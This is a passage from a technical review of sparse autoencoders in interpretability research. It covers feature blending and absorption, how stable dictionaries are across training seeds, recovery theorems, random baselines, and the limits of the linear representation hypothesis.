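The true dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss in this situation. Suppose features i and j are both present, with amounts mᵢ and mⱼ, but the limit leaves only latent i active. Tilting atom i towards feature j by a small amount ε recovers some of the missing feature and lowers the squared error by about 2εmᵢmⱼ. The tilt adds error on other inputs, but only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt lowers the loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this with five features, two of them active on average. They started an SAE at the true dictionary and limited it to an average of 1.8 active latents, and training moved its atoms away from the true features.

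The proof assumes an SAE without offsets and predicts a positive blend for any two features that occur together and compete for a place. In the experiments, however, uncorrelated features did not blend, and negatively correlated ones blended with a negative sign. The offsets in the trained SAEs probably account for the difference.

Too many active latents also caused blending, but many latents were still correct when an average of 18 were active. The SAE learned the right features when training started with too many active latents and reduced the number to 11. When training started with 2 and increased the number, many features stayed wrong, so the blends an SAE learns under a tight limit can persist after the limit is loosened.

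Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms, which should be higher when many atoms contain the same extra feature. On their synthetic data, this similarity was lowest at the true number. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they estimate about 200 to 250, whereas most public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. Classifiers that used only a few of an SAE's latents also performed best when the SAE had around 200 active.

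This estimate is rough. At another layer the similarity barely changed over a wide range, and a single limit may be too high for some latents and too low for others. In *A is for Absorption*, the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope were most accurate with roughly 25 to 100 active latents, so the best number may also depend on which features researchers test.

### Features that shrink or vanish

An SAE can also have the right atoms and still report the wrong amounts. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive a formula for the best SAE in a simplified setting. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, and there are no offsets and no L1 penalty. The activation is Wx, where the columns of W are the true feature directions and x lists their amounts. If the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons, the formula gives the true directions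 as the best atoms. The latent values are then

z = ReLU(WᵀWx)

and these can differ from x. Suppose one feature has a dimension to itself and two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. If the amounts are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposite pair mostly cancels, and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature has shrunk to second place and another has vanished. With three directions 120 degrees apart, amounts of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and 0. This happens without the L1 penalty, so it is separate from the shrinkage that the penalty causes. In the opposite-pair example, the SAE isn't at fault either. Amounts of 1.0 and 0.8 produce exactly the same activation as 0.2 and 0, so no method could tell them apart from that activation alone.

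Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE recovers the features fully if they are extremely sparse. Almost every input then has at most one active feature, so no other feature interferes with it. The proof also requires every two feature directions to be at least 90 degrees apart. A space of d dimensions can hold at most 2d such directions. In 768 dimensions, the result therefore covers at most 1,536 features, far fewer than researchers usually hope to find.

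The formula may also overstate how well the learned atoms match the true features. In the 120-degree example, the true atoms do not reconstruct the activation exactly, but an SAE with a fourth latent could reconstruct every point in the plane with atoms pointing east, west, north and south. This SAE would have a lower loss than the true dictionary, but its atoms would match at most one of the three features. The theorem allows for extra latents but does not account for this solution.

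As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted SAE, whose loss gives less weight to errors in activation coordinates that mix many features. Nobody can observe this mixing directly, so they use each coordinate's variance as a rough guide, assuming that coordinates with higher variance mix fewer features. On synthetic data, reweighting brought the latent values closer to the true amounts when the features were not very sparse. On Pythia-160M, the average score for how well a language model could explain the latents rose by 3.8 percentage points. This increase does not show that the SAE found more of the model's own features.

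### Spurious minima

Training may also stop at a dictionary that does poorly even on the training loss. Tang, Saini and colleagues study this problem in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), using a framework that covers SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders. In their simplest example, two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and almost never occur together. The SAE has two latents and can activate only one at a time. Suppose the first latent responds equally to both features and has the atom (½, ½), while the second is never active. The SAE then reconstructs each feature as (½, ½), with squared errors that add up to 1.

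No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone improves this dictionary, even though the correct dictionary has no error. A single latent cannot bring the total below 1, and the second latent receives no gradient because it is never active. This helps explain why resetting such "dead" latents during training improves results.

Tang and colleagues also show that hierarchies can produce absorption as a minimum of this kind. In a synthetic test with four known features, they found a solution that had almost no error but whose directions did not match the true ones. Their theory uses an approximate loss that counts only inputs with one active feature. The guarantee for this approximation is informative only if inputs average far fewer than one active feature, so the theorems apply to language models loosely at best.

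### Molecules and the return of lost features

Peng and colleagues argue that many of these blends should disappear in SAEs with enough latents and enough of them active at once. They call a learned direction that combines several true features a molecule. Suppose a model has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every pet in the data is a dog or a cat. The best dictionary depends on how many latents are available for this family:

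- With one latent, the best atom is the "pet" direction plus smaller amounts of "dog" and "cat". The latent is active for every pet.
- With two latents, the best atoms are "pet + dog" and "pet + cat". Each token needs only one active latent, but no latent is active for pets in general.
- With three latents, each feature can have its own latent, apart from the ambiguity between parent and child. Each token then needs two active latents.

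This account connects hedging, splitting and absorption, and suggests when a third latent is useful. If "pet" always has the same strength as "dog" or "cat", two molecules reconstruct everything exactly. If the strengths vary separately, a fixed molecule cannot match both strengths, and a separate "pet" latent reduces the error. Even then, an SAE with too few active latents may keep the molecules, because they need only one active latent per token.

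Their hierarchical recovery theorem covers families of one parent and two children. It assumes that the SAE has the right number of active latents, that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that the amounts of parent and child vary widely. Under these assumptions, the SAE has latents that are active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child in every sufficiently common family. The theorem does not guarantee the latents' directions, which the activations do not determine. It is consistent with the proof that an L1 penalty rewards absorption, because the objective in the theorem has no L1 penalty.

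Peng and colleagues tested the idea on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and looked for a latent that detects the prefix "a". With 512 latents, one latent detected at least 88% of the examples for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" detected every "ah" example but only 24% to 39% of the examples for the other three prefixes. Separate latents covered those three, and their atoms contained some of the general "a" direction. With 131,072 latents, one latent again detected at least 93% of each group, and there were also separate latents for the specific prefixes. The accuracy of the best "a" latent therefore follows a U-shaped curve as the dictionary grows.

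The recovery may be due more to the number of active latents than to the size of the dictionary. The largest SAE had 128 active latents, while the SAE with 2,048 latents had 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. This could also explain why absorption increased with width in Gemma Scope, if wider dictionaries need more active latents.

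The evidence that molecules break up into true features is weaker. Peng and colleagues describe the atoms of smaller SAEs as combinations of atoms from the largest one. For example, a latent for "transform" in an SAE with 4,096 latents combines directions for mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. This method treats the largest SAE's atoms as the true features, so it cannot show whether those atoms are also blends. Measuring the overlap between prefix atoms avoids this assumption. Their median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072, as expected if they no longer share a general "a" component. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested these predictions on the residual stream of a language model, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

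## Tests of recovery and of agreement between training runs

An SAE starts from random weights, and its loss has many local minima, so two runs on the same data can end with different dictionaries. Researchers measure the difference by training the SAE again with another random seed and comparing the two dictionaries.

### How researchers compare two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Most studies pair them by the cosine similarity of their atoms, which is 1 for atoms that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest method gives each atom its most similar partner in the other dictionary, so several atoms may share a partner. If one run has two nearly identical atoms for "Tuesday" and the other has only one, both count as matched. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing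 with the highest total similarity. One of the two "Tuesday" atoms then gets an unrelated partner. In practice the choice matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods matched almost the same atoms.

Researchers then either average the cosines or count the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7. Random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1, so a pair at 0.7 is almost certainly not a coincidence. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched atoms can still differ meaningfully. Two atoms that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other.

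Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They match the atoms and the encoder rows separately, and call a latent shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports how many latents meet this rule, along with the average best cosine and the fraction of atoms whose best cosine exceeds 0.7. These three figures can differ a lot for the same pair of SAEs, so percentages from different papers are often not comparable.

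Another approach is to run both SAEs on the same texts and correlate the values of their latents. This can match two latents whose atoms differ, as when a "Tuesday" atom contains some of the "day of the week" direction. Latents with similar atoms can also activate on different inputs. The TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had an average matched cosine of 0.81, but their active sets had an overlap of only 0.40, or about 23 of 40 active latents in common on a typical input.

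### Agreement between seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. The cosine similarities between matched latents formed two groups, one for latents with close counterparts and one for poorly matched "orphans". By the strict rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

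Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added run, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Latents without a counterpart were harder to explain on average than shared ones, but some had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and it was paired with an unrelated latent in the other run, with a cosine similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

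Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is too pessimistic. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and report an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. About 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and a language model rated the similarity of these pairs' explanations at 8.3 out of 10, against 1.7 for the worst-matched pairs. The average cosine rose with latent frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

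Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how agreement was measured. An average of 0.80 is possible even if a large minority of latents have no real counterpart, and Song and colleagues did not require the encoder rows to match. Their dictionaries were also half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is attainable but may not be typical.

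Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and estimated, for each latent, the probability that it has a match above 0.7 in another run. The average was about 0.75, but most latents had a probability near 0 or 1. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs (stable latents), while 10% reappeared in at most 5% (unstable latents).

The unstable latents mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable latents did. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Explanations for stable latents more often described phrases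 or groups of related meanings.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable atoms, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable atoms are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space, because the unstable atoms from one run span nearly the same subspace as those from another. In a synthetic test, they placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane. Different runs found the plane but chose different directions within it, and the atoms in that plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Outside the synthetic test, the subspaces have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so agreement on them is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane.

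The type of SAE also affects stability. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
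| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK ones. L1 SAEs reconstruct less well at a similar number of active latents, so they may agree partly because they learn less. This can't be the full explanation, since the L1 SAE with 91 active latents explained almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 and was clearly more stable. Song and colleagues found the opposite order on Pythia-160M. Their L1 SAEs had more latents that were almost never active, which lowered their average stability.

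Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, all found that TopK SAEs agree less between training runs when more latents are active. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M for each number of active latents, and counted a latent as stable if it had a match above 0.7 in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% were stable with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. The sharp drop at 256 is not surprising, because Pythia-70M has 512-dimensional activations and 256 is therefore the largest number of active latents for which the spark condition can hold. With 256 active latents, most latents were also almost never active, but only about 16% of the others were stable.

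Lim and colleagues also checked whether stable latents have the same function in each run. The values of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation. This is a better result than the overlap of 0.40 in Nelson and colleagues' experiment, but the correlation covers only stable latents and depends mostly on large values, whereas the overlap covers every latent and counts weak activations as much as strong ones.

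A latent's stability can be predicted fairly well from one run. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six simple statistics, and it ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single statistic was the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Atoms in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to put each atom. One possible reason for the result is that every run produces many latents for the concepts most important to the model.

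### More training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs need the hundreds of millions of tokens that researchers usually train them on. They trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. Even with the smaller amounts of data, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, and scores on other standard tests often did not improve steadily with more data.

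The atoms took much longer to settle. In BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, 2.2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule after 5 million tokens, 16.9% after 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million. In L1 SAEs, the share rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. An SAE can therefore perform almost as well as its better-trained counterpart even though most of its latents are different.

Ghosh and colleagues also report a looser measure, the share of latents whose atom and encoder row have the same partner, regardless of cosine similarity. For BatchTopK this was already 67% at 5 million tokens. But in two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs. With at least 16,384 latents this would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Many latents may therefore meet this measure only because neither they nor their partners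 have moved far from a common starting point. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern that starting all the Gemma Scope SAEs from one seed may have inflated earlier reports of matches between layers.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the extra data itself. The paper reports the same number of training steps at every dataset size, but also that each activation was used only once, in batches of 2,048. These cannot both be true, because 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 batches. If each activation was used once, the SAEs with less data were also trained for far fewer steps.

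Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as a dataset grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it approaches the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique. More data therefore removes sampling noise but cannot make a dictionary unique if several fit equally well.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs should share many latents even when they differ in size and training data. Their recovery principle is roughly that an SAE too small to hold every feature learns the most common ones first.

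As in their uniqueness theorem, they assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few atoms from a well-behaved dictionary. Consider an SAE with m latents, fewer than the number of true atoms. Let p be the probability that a particular atom is active on an input, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms outside the m most common. The theorem says that the SAE recovers every atom for which

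p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that depends on the required accuracy but not on the size of either dictionary. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the right atom and is active on nearly the right inputs. The idea behind this is that leaving out the rare atoms costs an error of about T(m), so a dictionary that misrepresented a much more common atom would have too high a loss.

The theorem shares the main assumptions of the hierarchical theorem, including the right number of active latents. It also requires that no atom always occurs together with another, a condition that hierarchies violate, so they need a separate theorem.

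The guarantee is numerically weak. If an atom's probability falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms the theorem covers grows only as the square root of the number of latents. For 4,096 latents, that is 64 times an unknown constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on the SAEs from their prefix experiment, which they had trained on the embeddings that Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B produced for about 90 million texts. They called an atom persistent if it had a match above 0.7 in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Of the atoms in the 4,096-latent SAEs, 73% were persistent for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model. Matching latents by the correlation of their values instead gave 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist.

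They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different selections of the texts, including one with only datasets built from Wikipedia and one with none of them. Between 26% and 59% of atoms had a match in the SAE trained on another selection. As a baseline they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. At most 15% of these directions matched between selections, and the median was 1%, so similar data alone are not enough to produce the matches. But PCA is a weak baseline, because when the data vary by nearly the same amount along several directions, a small change in the data can greatly rotate the directions PCA finds.

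These results are more compatible with Paulo and Belrose's than they seem. Seventy per cent of 4,096 atoms is about 2,900, which would be 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. The 30% that two Llama SAEs of that size shared is about 39,000. Many latents can recur across runs even when most of a large dictionary changes. The recovery principle predicts this pattern, because the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered rises as the dictionary grows, but they make up a smaller fraction of the dictionary. The matching rules also differ, since Peng and colleagues did not require the encoder rows to agree.

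Paulo and Belrose think that dictionaries diverge as they grow, whereas Peng and colleagues expect larger ones to recover more of the true features. Training several very large SAEs on the same language model with different seeds, and measuring both the number and the percentage of shared latents, would help to settle this. Features may also be easier to separate in an embedding model than in a language model, which has to track the current token and predict the next one.

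Finding the same atom in SAEs of every size does not prove that it is a true feature either. A tight cluster of similar texts could produce such an atom even if the model does not build its vectors by adding up features.

### Agreement and correctness

Testing whether training runs that agree more also learn more accurate atoms requires data with known features. Song and colleagues generated such data from 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. The average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms was 0.97 for a TopK SAE and 0.63 for an L1 SAE. Agreement between runs rose and fell with this score, so they propose measuring agreement instead when the true features are unknown.

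When the SAE was too large, with 160 latents for 80 features, its atoms matched the true ones at 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's freedom to represent one feature with several alternative atoms. However, part of the gap comes from the scoring, because only the 80 best latents count towards the match with the truth, while all 160 count towards agreement between runs. A language-model SAE could similarly contain many correct latents alongside surplus ones that change from run to run.

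The more serious problem is that runs can agree on the wrong atoms. The features in these experiments were independent, so blending them would have done little to lower the loss. When one feature implies another, absorption lowers the L1 penalty, and every run can learn the same wrong atoms. L1 SAEs were nevertheless the most stable type in the GPT-2 comparison. TopK SAEs on GPT-2 also became more stable as the number of active latents fell from 80 to 32, but a limit that is too tight produces blended atoms. Song and colleagues report that agreement drops too when the number is too low, but they show this only on synthetic data. Choosing the most stable setting on a real model could therefore produce a dictionary of reproducible blends. Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret because it rules out unique recovery.

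In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder recovery test with 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active on average. The SAEs' number of latents and sparsity matched the data. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did similarly badly. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, which is consistent with the recovery principle.

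This test may be harder than interpreting a real model in one respect. The average number of active features was 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with 7% (160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions) for the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues mainly studied on Gemma-2-2b. The test was easier in other respects, because the features were independent and added up exactly. The ranking of SAE types also depends on how the data are generated. When Nelson and colleagues generated features with negative as well as positive amounts, ordinary TopK SAEs agreed poorly between runs, with an average matched cosine of 0.61, compared with 0.94 for SAEs whose latents could be negative.

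*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a large standard dataset with known features, including correlated and hierarchical ones, to make such tests easier to compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a minimum standard, since an SAE that fails when activations really are sums of fixed directions is unlikely to succeed on a language model. Passing the test would not show that language models have such directions.

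### Random baselines

When the true features are unknown, researchers can test whether an SAE does better than a version that could not have learned the right atoms. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at or kept near their random starting values. In one version, the atoms never changed and only the encoder learned. In another, each atom could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, the encoder rows stayed random.

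They compared these versions with ordinary SAEs on reconstruction and three other tests. The interpretability test measures how well a language model can predict when a latent is active from a short description of it. Sparse probing measures how well the best single latent detects a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, such as the language people speak there. For BatchTopK SAEs at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, the results on three of the measures were:

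| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Atoms kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder rows | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the version with atoms kept near random directions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot certify that an SAE has found meaningful features, and they present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. No single baseline matched the ordinary SAE on every measure, so the result does not show that random dictionaries do just as well. Across the models and layers they tested, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

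The strongest baseline is also only partly random, because an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction learned from the data. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with the learned direction, reduced the variance explained to 0.69. But the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68, so these two tests do seem to depend little on the exact atoms.

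The experiment may also help explain why runs with different seeds learn different atoms. In an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, most atoms were still close to their random starting directions after 5% of training, although the variance explained had already reached 0.80, compared with a final value of 0.86. If the loss improves this much before the atoms move far, the remaining improvement can only weakly push different runs toward the same atoms. Agreement between runs would then keep growing long after reconstruction has levelled off, as Ghosh and colleagues found.

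Another baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially for the larger models, latents from the random copies got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models. The scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, which removed any consistent link between the text and the activations.

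A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still passes on information about which token it received. An SAE can therefore find latents for single tokens, which are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models most continued to respond to one or a few.

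Agreement between seeds separates trained from random weights more clearly. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds, even though the latents could still get high interpretability scores. The stable latents of the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on something the model learned, even if their atoms don't exactly match its features.

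## The linear representation hypothesis and what a linear decoder can express

The synthetic tests of recovery use activations that are sums of a few fixed directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a language model's activations have this form too. The weak version covers only some concepts, while the strong version covers all of them and adds that activations contain nothing else. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) credits the distinction to the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith.

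Few researchers dispute the weak version, because simple linear classifiers can read many properties from activations, and adding a fixed vector to activations can change a model's behaviour. The weak version is enough for an SAE to find some useful latents. But Elhage and colleagues raised the possibility of making a model safe by listing all its features and checking them. That would require something close to the strong version, because the list would leave out anything the model represents in another way.

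### The case against the strong version

Smith points out that many examples of linear features do not show that all features are linear. Csordás and colleagues add that interpretability researchers are converging on methods that can find only linear features, so the examples partly reflect the methods used to find them.

A bigger dictionary can obscure how a model represents its inputs. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions. Six atoms describe this completely. A dictionary with room for nine could instead learn an atom for each combination, such as "red circle", and would need only one active latent per input instead of two. These latents would be easy to label, but they would hide the fact that the model combines colours with shapes.

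Smith's deeper objection, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search through continuations favoured that move. The reasons are spread over the whole search, and no single vector has to contain them. Explanations in terms of features also have to stop somewhere, because if a model recognises Arabic by activating an "Arabic" feature, something still has to compute that feature.

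Much of this counts more against the idea that a complete list of features would explain a model than against the claim that activations are sums of directions. A network could carry out a search even if its activation at every step were a perfect sum of directions. There is also reason to expect a model to store features as directions, because a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs before applying its nonlinearity and so can pick out such a feature in one step. This favours linear codes for information the next layer uses immediately, but not necessarily for information the model unpacks over several steps.

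The strong version is also hard to refute. If nobody can interpret part of an activation, a defender can say that it consists of directions with unfamiliar meanings. An internal counter, for example, could have its own direction and a clear function without matching any property of the text. Better counterevidence would be a mechanism that clearly does something useful but that nobody can describe in terms of directions.

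### Linear features with several dimensions

Chris Olah, who helped write the definition of linearity in *Toy Models of Superposition*, later called it confusing because it combined two claims. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he keeps the word "linear" for a mathematical property with two parts:

- Features combine by addition.
- Scaling a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity but not its meaning.

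A linear feature in this sense can have more than one dimension. For example, a model could space the seven days of the week evenly around a circle centred on the origin. Moving outwards from the centre would make "Tuesday" stronger, and moving around the circle would change the day, so this arrangement satisfies the scaling rule. A model that placed Monday at distance 1 along a single direction, Tuesday at distance 2 and so on would break the rule, because doubling "Monday" would give "Tuesday". But the same arrangement would satisfy the rule if the feature were called "how late in the week it is", so the definition depends partly on how people describe the feature.

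Olah considers this property more important than whether features are one-dimensional. Most interpretability methods can adapt if some features have several dimensions, but if addition or scaling fails, researchers would have to rethink basics such as how to interpret a network's weights.

Linear classifiers cannot show whether a feature is one-dimensional, because a classifier for "Tuesday" finds a single direction even if the model stores the days on a circle. Olah suggests looking for continuity instead. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence for one continuous feature rather than seven related ones. But a continuous feature contains infinitely many directions, none of them special, and a dictionary can include only finitely many.

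### What the decoder can rebuild

In the usual SAE, a reconstruction is an offset plus a sum of a few atoms, each multiplied by a non-negative coefficient. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the set of these reconstructions as a cone, since any point in it can be scaled up without limit. With k active latents, the reconstructions fill many k-dimensional cones, one for each allowed set of atoms.

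These flat pieces can still contain a curve. Put Monday at (1, 0) on the circle and go anticlockwise, so that Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78). Four atoms pointing east, north, west and south can rebuild all seven days exactly with at most two active latents:

Tuesday = 0.62 × east + 0.78 × north

The east latent is active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and the north latent on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Neither represents Tuesday or days of the week in general. A dictionary with one atom per day would also reconstruct the days without error, using only one active latent per day. Its latents would be easy to name, but the order of the days would appear only in the angles between atoms, not in the codes.

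An SAE with a linear decoder can therefore reconstruct a curved feature, but no single latent represents the whole curve. The curve's shape can't be read from the dictionary either, because the four compass atoms can reconstruct every point in the plane, including the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no day. To find out that the activations form a circle, one has to study which latent values occur together.

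Some structures cause reconstruction problems. If a concept varies freely in 50 dimensions, an SAE with 40 active latents cannot capture all of that variation. If "French" and "Tuesday" interact instead of adding up, the SAE needs an extra atom for the combination to avoid reconstruction error.

### What the encoder can separate

The encoder adds its own restrictions, which vary by SAE type. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them from each latent's receptive field, the set of activations on which the latent is active.

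A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves this boundary but keeps it flat. Either kind of latent can be active on all examples of one concept and on nothing else only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

In a TopK SAE, only the k latents with the largest values are active, so each latent's receptive field depends on the other latents. If the only offset is the one subtracted from the activation, multiplying the centred activation by a positive number doesn't change which latents have the largest values, so TopK can separate concepts by angle but not by distance. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

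Hindupur and colleagues tested the first restriction on clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. A flat boundary could separate a cluster far from the origin from the others, but not one closer in. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every example of a concept and on no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. A latent would score 0.5 if it were active on all of the right cluster and two others of equal size. TopK latents did moderately badly on both clusters.

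In a second experiment, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters. BatchTopK was not tested, but it might avoid some of this problem because its number of active latents varies between inputs.

To show that other assumptions are possible, they built an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to distance from a learned point instead of to a direction. It scored 1 on both clusters in the plane. They also trained SAEs with 200 latents on DINOv2, an image model, using images from ten classes. SpaDE had the most class-specific latents and scored 1 on four classes, including gas pumps and a breed of dog. But this test rewards latents that match people's labels, which need not be the model's own units. The concepts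 in these experiments were also mutually exclusive, whereas a text can be French, polite and about Tuesday at the same time. SpaDE is restricted too, because it assumes that distance separates concepts.

These results concern what one latent can detect, so they don't contradict the linear representation hypothesis. A concept can have its own direction even when no flat boundary separates activations that contain it from those that don't, because other features push activations across any such boundary.

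### Storing features and reading them

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum Σ zᵢaᵢ, where zᵢ is the amount of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation gives zᵢ to within a small error ε.

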